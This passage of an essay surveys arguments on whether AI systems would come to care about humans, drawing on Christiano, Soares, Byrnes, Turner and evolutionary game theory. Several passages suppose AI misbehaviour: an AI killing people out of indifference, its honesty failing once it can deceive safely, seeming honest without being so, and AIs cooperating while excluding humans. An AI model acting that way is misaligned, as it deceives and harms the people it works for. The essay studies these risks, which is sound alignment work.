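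The disagreement is partly about whether each cause can produce some concern for others by itself or whether all of them are necessary. Parental care, the need to make credible promises, and learning from reward each seem able to produce some concern without the others, which supports Christiano. However, all three could depend on an earlier condition, such as a long childhood or a brain that treats the wishes of others as similar to its own. The causes would then not be independent, and if that condition is rare, kindness could be rare too.

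Christiano also questions the argument from the size of the genome. The human genome was large enough to produce minds that easily tell relatives from strangers and powerful strangers from powerless ones, yet people care a little about all of them, not only about relatives and useful allies.

In some ways, training seems more likely than evolution to produce kindness. Nobody was trying to make humans kind, whereas developers train AI systems to imitate people, many of whom are kind, and reward the systems for treating people well. A language model also uses the same parameters to predict what a person would write and to write its own replies, so the two processes may share more machinery than the example of the toe suggests. Soares and Yudkowsky could answer that a network can predict and imitate kindness without being kind, but that possibility doesn't show that a network would almost certainly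 lack kindness.

Christiano found one opposing argument compelling. Natural selection shaped our feelings while our ancestors were not very intelligent, but developers keep training an AI system as it becomes more intelligent. An intelligent agent can work out when kindness would put it at a disadvantage, and further training could then remove the kindness. He thinks this would happen only if kindness lowered the system's score in training.

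### Drawing the target around the bullet hole

Calling human kindness a success of evolution is a mistake because it defines success after seeing the result. Treating human kindness as a guide to other minds may involve the same mistake.

Christiano accepts this objection for traits such as a love of art. People's enjoyment of painting is poor evidence that AI systems will enjoy it, since we ask about painting only because we happen to like it. But any species about to build powerful machines would want to know whether the machines would kill it or be kind to it, however kind the species was itself. We would ask this question even if we weren't kind, so Christiano treats human kindness as fair evidence about the answer.

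This reply seems good if the question is whether an agent gives any weight to others' wishes, but Soares thinks the objection still applies to the particular form of kindness that people hope for. "Grant their wishes within a budget" may be a simple goal that many minds would have, but "Do right by them in a way they would recognise as reasonable" may be a standard we have defined to fit what humans happen to value.

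### Different ways to care a little

Soares's main reply to Christiano was that "satisfying the preferences of weak agents" could mean many things, most of which would be bad for us. For example, babies don't want to grow up, so an agent that took their present preferences literally might keep them as babies.

*Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?*, also from the 2025 supplement, lists several ways in which an AI might try to give people what they want:

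- It grants everybody's wishes, until someone wishes for humanity's destruction.
- It satisfies people's spite and desire for revenge along with their love.
- It governs people forever by the values of the 2020s.
- It lets people change, but pushes them towards becoming what it likes.
- It counts almost all living things equally as people, and builds a paradise for nematodes, the tiny worms that outnumber every other animal.

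Yudkowsky and Soares use these outcomes to show that a small amount of caring need not lead to a small amount of what people hope for. They don't predict any of them. A weak preference can also combine with other preferences. Many people want to preserve nature, but they might remove the mosquitoes that spread fatal diseases if they could, or at least anaesthetise the animals that larvae eat alive. An AI that wanted to preserve humans might similarly make changes to suit its own taste.

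Soares doubts that even humans are kind in the sense that Christiano needs. He might pay five dollars to give all fish what they want, but not if the same money could help them develop into creatures that understood friendship. The way people treat dogs gives his doubt some support. Many owners love their pugs, but breeders have shaped the breed to human taste so much that many pugs have trouble breathing.

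Christiano thought that ordinary kindness includes stopping and trying something else if the creatures you are trying to help hate what you are doing. He thought an AI could avoid killing people in the name of kindness by asking them what they want or leaving them alone, without working out what they would want after centuries of reflection. Soares answered that creatures with inconsistent wishes might agree to every step and still reach an outcome they would have rejected at the beginning.

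The list shows that caring a little doesn't guarantee a good outcome, but not how likely the bad outcomes are. You could list just as many ways to misread a request for a cup of tea, but most people would still bring the tea. An AI that learned about helping from human writing might also learn what people ordinarily mean by it. During the exchange, Soares became slightly more willing to believe that an AI would keep people alive and alter them, and put the chance of this at one in a thousand or more.

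The treatment of cows is a simpler problem for Christiano's argument. People devote some resources to what animals want but far more to raising them for meat, often in conditions the animals would do almost anything to escape. A little kindness helps the weak only if the agent's other goals don't outweigh it. Christiano was considering an AI that would kill people out of indifference, so his argument doesn't apply to one with a strong reason to harm them.

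### Competition as a source of cooperative values

In a talk in San Diego in December 2025, Millidge made a different case for expecting cooperative values. He considered a future in which many AI systems compete for resources and none controls the rest. The writer Scott Alexander had warned in his essay *Meditations on Moloch* that such competition would destroy everything people value, because any agent that spent resources on something other than winning would lose to one that didn't.

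Millidge replies that human values came from just this kind of competition. Our ancestors competed for limited resources, and groups that cooperated did well if they could keep their members from cheating. He thinks affection holds groups together, while anger leads people to punish cheats and envy leads them to resist anyone who becomes too powerful. Many other mammals have something like these feelings. People later turned them into ideas such as duty and justice, which they could teach their children.

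He also argues that competition can leave more than one kind of winner. Many species of plankton coexist even though they compete fiercely in much the same sunlit water. One reason is that when a species becomes common, other species benefit from specialising in eating it or resisting it, so it loses some of its advantage.

Millidge doesn't think competition always produces cooperative values. He gives six conditions for it to do so, and describes how AI systems might meet or fail them.

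| Condition | Why it matters | How it might apply to AI systems |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Roughly equal power | Several agents together can restrain any one of them | One system may become stronger than all the others combined |
| Gains from cooperation | Agents need something to gain by working together | A system that wants only paperclips and one that wants only staplers may have little to trade |
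| Policing of defection | Cheats would otherwise do better than cooperators | Systems that can read one another's minds may have no need for the values that deter cheating |
| Memory and reputation | A cheat must expect to meet people who know about it | Systems may remember every past dealing |
| Communication | Agents need to make agreements | Systems may exchange thoughts directly, or even merge |
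| Limited computation | Agents need simple rules because they can't work out every case | Systems may be able to calculate exactly when cheating pays |

The condition about power can hold even when one system is stronger than any other. Suppose ten systems each have a strength of 1 and another has a strength of 5. None of the ten could resist it alone, but together they could, so it has a reason to treat them well. At a strength of 20, it would no longer have that reason.

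Memory and reputation matter among people too. According to the National Humanities Center page, where a society is unstable or its members move about, people can gain by deceiving only some others some of the time, so we should expect a capacity for betrayal to persist. AI systems that met repeatedly and forgot nothing would have much less to gain from betrayal. In the condition for reciprocity, *w* > *c*/*b*, the chance of another meeting (*w*) would be close to 1, so helping would be worthwhile whenever the benefit (*b*) exceeded the cost (*c*) by a reasonable margin.

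But an agent that cooperates because it benefits from doing so doesn't necessarily value its partners for their own sake, as real friendship requires. In comments on the talk, one critic said that people drop habits as soon as those habits stop being useful. As a child, he had learned to ask his parents for lifts, and he stopped when he grew up. If cooperation is a habit of this sort, an agent will abandon its allies once it sees that it would benefit from abandoning them.

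Limited computation is the condition most relevant to this objection. Like Piccinini and Schulz, Millidge thinks agents rely on simple rules because they can't calculate the best choice every time, and he regards values as rules of this kind. He accepts that a powerful enough AI might do without such rules and calculate when to cooperate each time. A society of such AIs might look civilised even though none of them cared about the others.

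Another critic pointed out that companies have reputations and make agreements, but nobody would want a world with companies but no people. AI systems might likewise cooperate with one another and leave humans out. This is a serious problem because Millidge's argument concerns agents with the power to help or restrain one another, and humans might be unable to do either. He suggested connecting human brains to computers so that people could take part. In reply to the comments, he agreed that cooperation among AI systems need not include humans or lead to values that we would consider good.

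His argument and Christiano's therefore support different conclusions. Competition may commonly produce cooperation between agents of similar power, but that is little evidence of how they will treat the powerless. For that, Christiano's evidence is that people sometimes care about cows, even though cows can't join alliances or punish betrayal.

### What one observed case can show

Humans show that natural selection can produce at least a little kindness towards the weak. How much we can infer from this about how often it does so depends on what we believed beforehand.

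Suppose some fraction of the processes that produce intelligent minds make those minds at least slightly kind. Someone with no idea what that fraction is might treat every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely, and so give a 1/2 chance that any particular mind is kind. After observing one kind mind, they should raise the chance that the next one is kind to 2/3.

A sceptic might start with a chance of 1 in 100, as if they had begun with no idea and then met 98 minds that were all unkind. After the same observation of humans, the sceptic should raise the chance to 2 in 101, or about 2%. That is nearly double the starting estimate, but the two people still disagree greatly.

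Nobody has met 98 unkind minds of human intelligence, so the sceptic has to defend the starting estimate with arguments such as Soares's. The single human case has much more effect on someone undecided between the two starting points. Human kindness had a 50% chance under one and a 1% chance under the other, so observing it favours the first by 50 to 1. Someone who gave them equal weight at the start should now be about 98% confident in the first, and should put the probability that the next mind is kind at about 65%.

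These calculations assume that we could have observed a different result. If only kind species can cooperate well enough to develop science, every species that discusses the question will find that it is kind, however rare kindness is among evolved animals. Our kindness would still be evidence that other civilisations are kind, but not that AI systems will be, because developers can make an AI system intelligent without it first having to build a civilisation.

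The result also depends on which minds we count. If lions count, there are many unkind cases, though lions probably can't think about what a cub wants. The calculations assume the next mind comes from the same source as ours, but a trained network comes from a different optimisation process. After reading the exchange between Christiano and Soares, one participant became more confident that evolved aliens would be kind, but still expected AI systems not to be kind, because their training continues after they become intelligent.

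## The view that values are made by learning within a lifetime

Training shapes a neural network while it is still learning about the world, and something similar happens to people. Nobody inherits a wish for their friend Ana's broken wrist to heal, because Ana didn't exist when their ancestors were having children. Some AI alignment researchers therefore think that selection produced human values only indirectly, by producing a brain that learns and a reward function. A reward function is a rule that scores the learner's situation or actions and so steers what it learns to want. On this view, each person's values come from their own experience.

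### What a genome cannot specify

The AI researcher Alex Turner gave an influential argument for this view in *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022). Suppose a developer wants an AI to value trees, and plans to reward it whenever it believes that there are more of them. Before training, the AI has no concept of a tree, and the developer can't know which parts of the network will encode it. Turner argues that the same problem applies to the genome. If people learn what death, family and cheating are, the genome can't specify beforehand which brain cells will encode these ideas. It therefore can't hardwire a circuit that detects and rewards thoughts about a friend's welfare.

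Genes can wire circuits to the senses because the nerve cells that carry signals from the eye are in predictable places. Turner accepts that an innate circuit could produce a reward in response to a rough visual pattern, such as a cute face.

The brains of people who are blind from birth are organised very differently from those of sighted people. Turner uses this to answer the possible objection that everybody's idea of a person ends up in much the same part of the brain, because everybody learns to see edges, then shapes, then people. A circuit that detected the idea of a person only where sighted people have it would miss it in blind people, who would then lack any concern for others that depended on the circuit. Turner first put the chance that evolution had found some other way to detect such thoughts at under 4%, raised it to about 8% after talking to another researcher, and later lowered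 it to 3%.

These odds seem too low, because geese apparently have a way round part of the problem. A gosling follows whatever suitable object it saw between 13 and 16 hours after hatching, which is usually its mother but can be a boot or a box. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes suggests that the gosling may have a crude innate detector that responds to anything roughly like a mother. For those few hours, the detector's signal trains another part of the brain to recognise whatever the gosling is looking at, and then the training stops. The gosling becomes attached to a particular goose even though its genes contain no description of her.

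Turner's argument is therefore strong against the idea that people inherit a list of things to value, but it doesn't rule out simple innate signals that become attached to learned ideas. He and Quintin Pope developed this into shard theory, the view that human values are many learned tendencies, or "shards", that grew out of simple innate reward circuits. Each shard is active in certain situations.

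*The heritability of human values*, a critique of shard theory, draws on behaviour genetics, the study of how genes contribute to differences between people. One reply estimates that the innate reward circuits would take perhaps thousands of lines of code to describe, while an adult's desires would take millions or billions. Genes could still make people's values differ by making some rewards stronger in some people than in others, just as some people are more sensitive to pain.

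### A learning part and a steering part

Byrnes has tried to work out which innate signals could make people care about one another. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), he divides the brain into a learning part and a steering part. The learning part, which includes the cortex and the amygdala, starts out largely random and builds a model of the world from experience. The steering part, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains genetically specified circuits, including the reward function that makes pain bad and eating when hungry good. It has no concept of a friend or a hospital, only rough detectors and signals about bodily states.

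Fear of spiders shows how the two parts work together. An innate detector responds to a skittering movement and makes the person tense. A predictor in the learning part then learns which thoughts go with that reaction, so the word "spider" or a web in the basement can soon produce the same tension. The steering part can treat this prediction as if the detector had responded. This is useful because people would learn to close their eyes if only the sight of a spider were unpleasant.

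Byrnes thinks people also have innate detectors for faces, voices, touch and ways of walking. Any of these turns on a signal in the steering part that marks the current thought as about a person. After some learning, just thinking of somebody can turn on the signal too.

Suppose Ben sees his friend Ana slip on the ice and break her wrist. On Byrnes's account, this is what happens in Ben's brain:

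1. Ana's face and cry set off Ben's person detectors, and his eyes and attention turn to her.
2. The person signal briefly stops Ben attending to his own bodily sensations. His cortex contains models of what bodily feelings are like, and for a fraction of a second these settle into whatever fits the scene in front of him, which is pain.
3. A predictor has learned over Ben's life which of these models go with his own displeasure. It now responds to the model of pain and predicts displeasure.
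4. The steering part receives this prediction together with the person signal. The combination indicates that somebody else seems to be suffering.
5. Another signal in the steering part registers Ana as a friend, so her apparent suffering produces a negative reward. If it registered her as an enemy, the reward would be positive.
6. Ben's momentary arousal on recognising Ana, which reflects how important she seems to him, makes the reward larger or smaller.
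7. The learning part connects this unpleasantness with the thought of Ana in pain, and relief with the thought of her getting better. Ben comes to want her to recover, and the thought of her pain can trouble him the next day when she isn't there.

In simplified form, the reward is

friend or enemy (+1 or −1) × importance × how the other person seems to feel

In an example with invented numbers, if Ana's apparent feeling is scored −5 and her importance to Ben is 2, his reward is −10. If a friendly stranger with an importance of 0.2 seemed to feel the same, Ben's reward would be −1. It would be +10 if the same feeling seemed to come from a rival who matters to him as much as Ana.

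According to Byrnes, the predictor learns only while Ben is attending to his own body. While he attends to Ana, it still makes predictions, but nothing corrects them. It therefore doesn't learn that Ana's falls don't hurt him, even though his own wrist is fine.

Byrnes is very confident about the division of the brain and the role of predictors, but he calls this circuit speculative and "oversimplified at best". He can only guess which cells carry the person signal, though he suggests looking in the regions that receive output from the brain's face detector. His ideas have also changed quickly. In June 2026, he added a note to an earlier essay, *Valence & Liking / Admiring*, advising people not to bother reading it.

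### Sympathy and approval

In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes divides the rewards from this circuit into four kinds.

| | The other person isn't thinking about you | The other person is thinking about you |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Friend** | Sympathy reward: you want them to be happy | Approval reward: you want them to like and admire you |
| **Enemy** | Schadenfreude reward: you want them to suffer | Provocation reward: you want to pick a fight |

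Approval reward doesn't need a separate circuit. When Ana looks Ben in the eye, his person detectors respond strongly, and at that moment she is usually thinking about him. If she seems pleased, he is rewarded while thinking that she is pleased with him, so he learns to want her approval. Byrnes thinks people come to imagine such approval even when alone, and that this produces pride and a wish to follow social norms. *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* similarly argues that approval and disapproval have worked as reward and punishment since early in human history, and that this helped spread norms.

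Ben's wish for Ana's good opinion is at least partly about himself, so sympathy reward is the better candidate for the source of other-regarding values. But it often fails. Ben may not be thinking about the person who is suffering, or may not really see them as a person, for example if he is looking at a deformity instead of a face. He may regard them as an enemy or as unimportant, or wrongly believe they are fine. He may also feel sympathy for things that have no feelings, such as teddy bears.

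People also have a motive to avoid sympathy. Ana's pain is unpleasant for Ben, and he can feel better by helping her, but also by looking away or deciding that she is exaggerating. Byrnes finds it more puzzling that anybody keeps looking. He suggests that people do so because they enjoy thinking of themselves as compassionate, because anxiety holds their attention against their will, and because they feel love and want company.

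Sympathy can be harmful even when it works. For example, it gives Ben some reason to slip an antidepressant into an unhappy friend's drink without asking her. Byrnes thinks approval reward usually prevents this, because people also want their friends to approve of how they are treated.

### Whether empathy comes free

Millidge thinks empathy can begin without a special circuit, though he called this view "pretty speculative" when he set it out in *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* (2023). A brain can't experience every possible situation, so it has to learn a model that predicts the rewards of new situations from those it has met. A useful model of the world will represent "I am being hugged" and "she is being hugged" in similar ways, because both involve hugging. If the brain has learned that the first is rewarding, it may predict a reward for the second as well.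 A learner with a purely selfish reward function could then come to value another's happiness. On this view, evolution could extend or restrict this basic empathy, for example by excluding rivals.

In *Against empathy-by-default*, Byrnes replies that learners easily distinguish similar things. Tofu and feta look alike, but someone who dislikes tofu won't keep disliking feta for that reason after tasting it. People can distinguish their own meal from a friend's at least as easily, because only their own meal relieves their hunger.

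A baby who likes hugs might at first feel pleased to see someone else hugged, but the reward it expects doesn't come. If the baby starts by expecting a reward of 4 and each disappointment halves that expectation, it will expect only about 0.1 after five such hugs. Byrnes concludes that empathy of this kind would disappear early in childhood unless something stopped the brain from correcting it.

Millidge answered that the brain may have a mechanism that supplies real rewards when these predictions occur. This brings his view much closer to that of Byrnes, whose circuit also relies on the similarity between one's own feelings and another person's, but adds an evolved arrangement that prevents the brain from unlearning the connection. If Millidge's original claim were right, an AI system that learned from reward might acquire some empathy without anyone intending it, but if an evolved mechanism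 is necessary, developers would probably have to build an equivalent.

Piccinini and Schulz predict that their recruit would keep caring about his comrades long after the rewards stopped. Byrnes thinks that a desire is unlearned once it stops predicting reward, so on his account the recruit's concern would survive only if innate sympathy continued to support it.

*Reward Association With Mental States Shapes Empathy and Prosocial Behavior* reports four online experiments, with 1,500 US adults, on whether people come to value someone's happiness when it predicts a reward for themselves. According to USC Dornsife, the researchers' college, participants began to care more about that person, and the effect, though subtle, continued after the rewards stopped. This fits Piccinini and Schulz's prediction, but an online experiment is too short to show whether such concern would last for years. The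 participants presumably also had whatever innate sympathy people have, which could have sustained the new concern.

### The other's good or the reward

If reward made Ben care about Ana, we might suspect that he really wants the reward and that her recovery is only a way to get it. This suspicion is a version of hedonism, with a brain signal in place of pleasure.

Turner argued against this inference in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). In the kind of training he considered, reward comes after the learner acts and strengthens whatever led to the act. The learner never has to think about the reward, and people care about their friends long before they learn that brains have reward systems. When Ben was small and shared a toy to make a friend smile, he was thinking about the friend, so the reward strengthened his tendency to act on such thoughts.

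Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably prefers getting the reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting the reward. Suppose Ben were offered a pill that would make him feel wonderful while Ana lay on the ice. If he would reliably take the pill and leave her there, he is a reward optimizer.

Turner limited his claim to training methods that simply strengthen or weaken the tendencies behind past acts. Critics point out that many agents plan by predicting how much reward each option will bring and choosing the best. It seems natural to say that these agents aim at reward, and people plan too. The methods Turner had in mind can also produce a network that plans. Turner has since accepted that his argument is weaker for language models, because they have learned about reward from text before anyone trains them with it. Training could therefore strengthen an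 existing wish for reward.

However, a planner can use predicted reward to score its options without aiming at reward. Ben has to judge the pill before he takes it. On Byrnes's account, thoughts can produce rewards, so the thought of Ana lying injured while he feels wonderful is unpleasant, and the plan seems bad to him even though it would make him feel good. Many people refuse addictive drugs for a similar reason, although they believe the drugs would be very pleasant. To want the pill, Ben would have to value his own reward more than Ana's welfare. Some people may be like this, but learning from reward doesn't guarantee it.

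In slides from 2026, de Font Reaulx describes a related puzzle. Whatever serves as reward in people should be simple enough to be an innate signal, but should also be something they try to achieve. Turner and Byrnes in effect split these roles between innate reward, which trains the brain, and learned desires, which give people their aims.

If Byrnes is right that the brain unlearns desires that stop predicting reward, then reward still limits which desires survive. Ben could want Ana to recover for her own sake and still lose that desire if the steering part of his brain stopped rewarding it. Looking away is harder to reconcile with real concern, because someone who crosses the road to avoid seeing a person in distress chooses their own comfort over that person's good. The same reward can therefore teach people both to care about others and to avoid caring.

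### Which process AI training resembles

If values come from lifetime learning, the gap between fitness and what people want is a less direct guide to AI training than many alignment researchers have assumed. Human brains are rewarded for things like food, warmth and the happiness of friends, not for fitness itself, and people do generally want these things. On this view, humans are an example of learners that came to want roughly what they were rewarded for.

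AI training has something in common with both processes, but doesn't match either.

| | Natural selection | Learning within a lifetime | Training a network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What changes | Genes in a population | Connections in one brain | Parameters in one network |
| When feedback comes | Through survival and reproduction | From moment to moment | After examples or attempts at a task |
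| What determines the feedback | The environment | Innate circuits and experience | Developers' choice of data and scoring |
| When it stops | It continues while organisms reproduce | It continues through life | Often before people use the system |

Training resembles lifetime learning more closely than it resembles natural selection, both in what it changes and how often. This affects Yudkowsky and Soares's argument, which contrasts the genome's small capacity with a large language model's. On the lifetime view, the genome corresponds most closely to the code that sets up training, and the trained network corresponds to an adult brain, with roughly 100 trillion connections. Human brains have plenty of room for separate rules about when to be friendly, yet people often acquire a general concern for others. A large network's capacity is therefore not a good reason to think it couldn't acquire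 one too.

The resemblance is limited because a child begins with innate social rewards and a network doesn't. Developers usually score what a system produces, whereas Byrnes's sympathy reward responds to what a person believes and imagines. Language models also begin by learning to predict enormous amounts of human writing, and childhood has no close equivalent. Developers also do something like natural selection when they try many designs and keep the ones that work best. Lifetime learning is the better comparison for how a network acquires its goals, but it means we can infer little from human kindness about networks whose reward functions contain nothing like sympathy.

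### Building the drives on purpose

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes considers how programmers might supply what is missing. He has in mind a future AI that learns much as the brain does and whose reward function they can write. He would leave out schadenfreude and provocation, perhaps by making the friend-or-enemy signal always indicate a friend.

Sympathy alone would be dangerous in a very powerful AI. An AI that wanted only for people to feel pleasure might strap everyone to a table and give them heroin. Byrnes therefore wants to add approval reward, which in people leads to pride in being honest and in respecting what others want.

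The programmers would need to give the AI concepts of human emotions and label them so that the reward function could respond to them. They would also need to ensure that the AI used these concepts when it noticed or thought about people, and that doing so produced sympathy and approval rewards. Byrnes suggests that the AI could learn partly by watching videos of people and talking to them.

He discusses three ways in which this could go wrong:

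- The AI might feel no sympathy for people, or might spend resources on teddy bears that people need.
- Its honesty might depend on a fear of being caught, which would disappear once it was powerful enough to deceive everyone safely. Byrnes thinks that pride in being honest could survive such power, but only if the AI acquired it in the right way.
- Its wish for everybody to feel pleasure might slowly defeat its respect for social norms, for example by changing the norms a little at a time.

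To get the right kind of pride, Byrnes would make confusion unpleasant for the AI and understanding pleasant, and hope that it came to admire people who look for the truth and to take pride in being like them. He thinks he came to care about honesty this way himself. He would rather not start with approval, because an AI that wanted a particular person's approval would probably learn to seem honest before it learned to be honest.

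Byrnes hasn't solved the problem of when the AI should stop learning what to value. If new rewards keep changing its reactions, it may eventually find situations, such as those new technology makes possible, where the rewards no longer match what its programmers intended. If its reactions stop changing, its ideas about the world will still develop, and the old reactions may no longer apply to the right things. Byrnes leans towards letting the learning continue, since human values also keep changing. His favourite plan is to build an AI that wants to work out how to protect the world from dangerous AI systems and explain the options to people. He says he expects even this plan to fail, but the other plans he can think of seem worse to him.

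## Whether selection can act on motives or only on behaviour

Byrnes's sympathy reward needs an innate circuit. Unless that circuit spread by chance, ancestors who had it must have left more descendants than those who lacked it. But a motive affects reproduction only if it has some effect outside the person's head. The three parents on the river bank jump equally often, so the difference in their motives has no effect on reproduction.

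A motive can affect reproduction by changing what a person does. For example, a parent who only dreads grief may not try to save his drowning child if he expects to get over the loss quickly. A motive can also change what other people do, if they know it or can guess it. Frank's shop owner chooses a manager because she can tell that he cares about her, before he has done any work.

### Letting preferences evolve

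For decades economists took people's preferences as given and worked out what behaviour would follow. Biologists mostly left preferences out and modelled the evolution of behaviour directly. In 1992 the economists Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari combined the two approaches in what economists now call the indirect evolutionary approach. *Evolutionarily stable preferences* (Alger, 2022) reviews the three decades of work that followed.

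In these models, people meet and choose what to do according to their preferences. Their choices determine each person's material payoff, such as food or money. People with larger payoffs have more offspring, who inherit their parents' preferences with occasional changes. What people want can therefore differ from what determines how many offspring they have. A farmer who cares about her neighbour's harvest may spend a morning mending his fence, but only her own harvest affects how many children she can feed.

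*Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (2021) explains why selfish farmers need not take over, even though they always do what is best for their own harvest. Caring about her neighbour directly lowers a farmer's payoff, because she no longer does what is best for herself. It also affects her payoff indirectly, because her neighbour may act differently towards someone who cares about him. If the indirect gain outweighs the direct loss, she ends up with more than a selfish farmer would have had in her place.

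### Two people who work side by side

Bester and Güth (1998), in *Is altruism evolutionarily stable?*, worked out a simple case. Two people each decide how much effort to put into their own work. If one puts in *x* and the other *y*, the first receives

*x*(*k* + *my* − *x*)

and the second receives *y*(*k* + *mx* − *y*). The number *k* is what a unit of effort yields when nobody else is working. Subtracting *x* makes each extra unit of effort less worthwhile than the one before. The number *m* is the effect of the other person's effort on the return to one's own. It is positive for neighbours who keep up the same irrigation channel and negative for two boats that fish the same small lake.

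Each person tries to maximise their own payoff plus *a* times the other's. A selfish person has a weight *a* of 0, while someone who cares about both equally has a weight of 1. Suppose for now that each can see the other's weight. The first person's best effort is then

*x* = [*k* + *m*(1 + *a*)*y*]/2

When *m* is positive, a person who cares more works harder, because her work also benefits her partner. Her partner then works harder too, adding *m*(1 + *b*)/2 units of effort for each extra unit of hers, where *b* is the weight he puts on her payoff.

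To find out which weight selection favours, suppose a slight increase in *a* leads her to add a little effort. Each extra unit raises her partner's payoff by *my*. She has already increased her effort to the point where her own loss from another unit is *a* times that gain, so the direct effect is a loss of *amy*. Each unit that her partner adds in response is worth *mx* to her, so the indirect effect is a gain of *mx* × *m*(1 + *b*)/2. The weight is stable when the loss and the gain are equal. If everybody has the same weight, then *x* = *y* and *a* = *b*, and the condition becomes

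*a* = *m*(1 + *a*)/2, or *a* = *m*/(2 − *m*)

When *m* is 0.5, the stable weight is 1/3. With *k* set at 10, the payoffs are as follows.

| | With a selfish partner | With a partner whose weight is 1/3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A selfish person receives | 44.4 | 46.5 |
| A person whose weight is 1/3 receives | 44.6 | 46.9 |

In a mixed pair, the altruist gets 44.6 and her selfish partner gets 46.5. Two selfish people get 44.4 each, so the altruist does slightly better than a selfish person would have done with the same partner. In a large population of mostly selfish people, most selfish people are paired with each other, so altruists can spread even though they do worse than their own partners. A selfish newcomer among altruists gets less than they do. The advantage is small, and even two altruists get less than the 50 each that they would get if both put in 10 units of effort.

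When *m* is −0.5, the same formula gives a weight of −0.2, which is spite. A man who would accept a slightly smaller catch to reduce his rival's keeps his boat out longer, and a rival who knows this fishes less. Selfish boats would get 16 each, but a spiteful newcomer gets slightly more, so spite spreads until everybody gets 15.6. Bester and Güth did not allow negative weights, so they found that selfishness was stable in such cases. According to *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, Friedel Bolle and Alex Possajennikov extended the model to spite in 2000.

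Selection can therefore act on motives when they are visible, but it need not favour kindness. In *What to maximize if you must*, Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007) proved more generally that in almost every game, and for almost every way in which a person's preferences could depart from their actual payoff, some degree of departure benefits the person. The departure could be kindness, spite or overconfidence. Real people meet both irrigation channels and small lakes, so a single inherited weight would have to suit the mixture, unless people could tell the two situations apart and care more in one than in the other.

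### When nobody can see the motive

If the weights are hidden, the partner cannot respond to a change in *a*. The loss of *amy* remains but the gain disappears, so selection reduces *a* to zero. With the same numbers as before, a hidden altruist among selfish people gets 44.1, while the selfish people get 44.4. A hidden selfish person among altruists gets 47.3, while the altruists get 46.9.

In *Evolution of Preferences* (2007), the economists Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya studied the cases in between by letting each person recognise a partner's preferences with a probability anywhere from zero to one. If we add this probability, *p*, to Bester and Güth's example, the partner's response counts only *p* times as much, and the stable weight becomes *pm*/(2 − *pm*). When *m* is 0.5, the weight falls from 1/3 when people always recognise each other's weights to 1/7 when they do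 so half the time, and to about 0.03 when they do so one time in ten.

Dekel and his colleagues allowed any preferences, not only a weight on the other's payoff. They found that when preferences are fully visible, a population can be stable only if its members reach an efficient outcome. Otherwise newcomers could recognise one another and cooperate among themselves while treating everybody else as the residents do. These newcomers need not care about one another, and could even be indifferent between all outcomes. When preferences are hidden, a population can be stable only if nobody could increase their own material payoff by acting differently. For outcomes in which people don't act at random, both results mostly still hold when preferences are almost fully visible or almost fully hidden, except that even a tiny chance of recognition can make an inefficient outcome unstable.

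Visible concern can also support cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players gets more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both get more if both cooperate than if both defect. *The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas* (Salahshour and Couzin, 2025) simulates players who each give the other's payoff a weight between 0 and 1 and their own payoff the rest. All players can see each other's weights, and those who get more have more offspring.

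Suppose two cooperators get 4.5 each and two defectors get 1 each, while a defector who meets a cooperator gets 5 and the cooperator gets nothing. Take a player who gives her own payoff a weight of 0.85 and her partner's a weight of 0.15. If her partner cooperates, she values cooperating at 4.5 and defecting at 0.85 × 5, or 4.25, so she cooperates. If he defects, she values cooperating at 0.15 × 5, or 0.75, and defecting at 1, so she defects. Players who give their partner's payoff a weight below 0.1 always defect, those with a weight above 0.2 always cooperate, and those in between do what their partner does. A selfish player defects even though he can see that a partner in this middle range will then defect too, so he gets only 1.

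Salahshour and Couzin started with a purely selfish population. Players with some concern for others invaded it, and cooperation evolved when mutual cooperation was worth more than 4 and defecting against a cooperator was worth 5. The player whose concern for her partner has a weight of 0.15 cares about him equally whether or not he cooperates. She refuses to help a defector because she would lose more by helping than that much concern justifies. She therefore looks like someone who helps only in return for help, and Alexander would probably have described her that way.

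People can also use what they know about others to choose their partners. In *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (2023), pairs are stable only if no two people could both do better by leaving their partners for each other. Selfish people can still be at a disadvantage because they may stay in an arrangement that is inefficient for both partners.

Like Frank's account, all these results depend on signs of concern that selfish people can't easily copy. Salahshour and Couzin call the assumption that people can recognise one another's altruism "crucial", and suggest it may hold in small groups or where people have reputations. If selfish people could convincingly pretend to have a weight of 1/3, the actual weight would again fall to zero.

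### Doing what would be best if others did the same

Assortment gives selection another way to favour something other than selfishness, even when nobody can see anyone's motives. In 2013 Alger and the economist Jörgen Weibull asked which preferences would be stable if people with similar preferences met more often than by chance. Their answer was a type that they called *Homo moralis*. This person considers the payoff they would get given what their partner actually does, and also the payoff they would get if their partner did the same as they did. They choose whatever maximises

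(1 − *s*) × the first payoff + *s* × the second

Here *s* measures the strength of assortment. For siblings who inherit their preferences from their parents, it is 1/2, the same as their relatedness in Hamilton's rule.

A newcomer who tries a different level of effort will sometimes meet another newcomer trying the same level. The newcomers' average payoff therefore combines what their effort earns against the residents' usual effort with what it earns against itself. Selection favours the level that makes this average largest, and *Homo moralis* aims directly at that level.

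In the irrigation channel example, with *s* at 1/3, everyone of the *Homo moralis* type puts in 7.5 units of effort. Altruists with a weight of 1/3 also put in 7.5 units when they work together. Both types then have the same number of children, and neither can replace the other. They behave differently if the partner breaks a leg and does no work. Her neighbour's effort can't help her, because she is doing no work for it to make more productive. The altruist therefore cuts his effort to 5, as a selfish person would, and gets 25. *Homo moralis* puts in 6, because that level would be better if everyone chose it, and gets 24, so he gives up one unit without helping his partner.

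*Homo moralis* is therefore closer to the person who feeds travellers only because the rule requires it than to someone who cares about others. He considers only his own payoffs, one actual and one imaginary, and neither includes his partner's welfare. Alger and Weibull's result shows that selection can favour unselfish behaviour between people who can't see each other's motives. It doesn't show that those people have other-regarding values, though in some situations people who do have them would reproduce just as well.

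### Many wants instead of one

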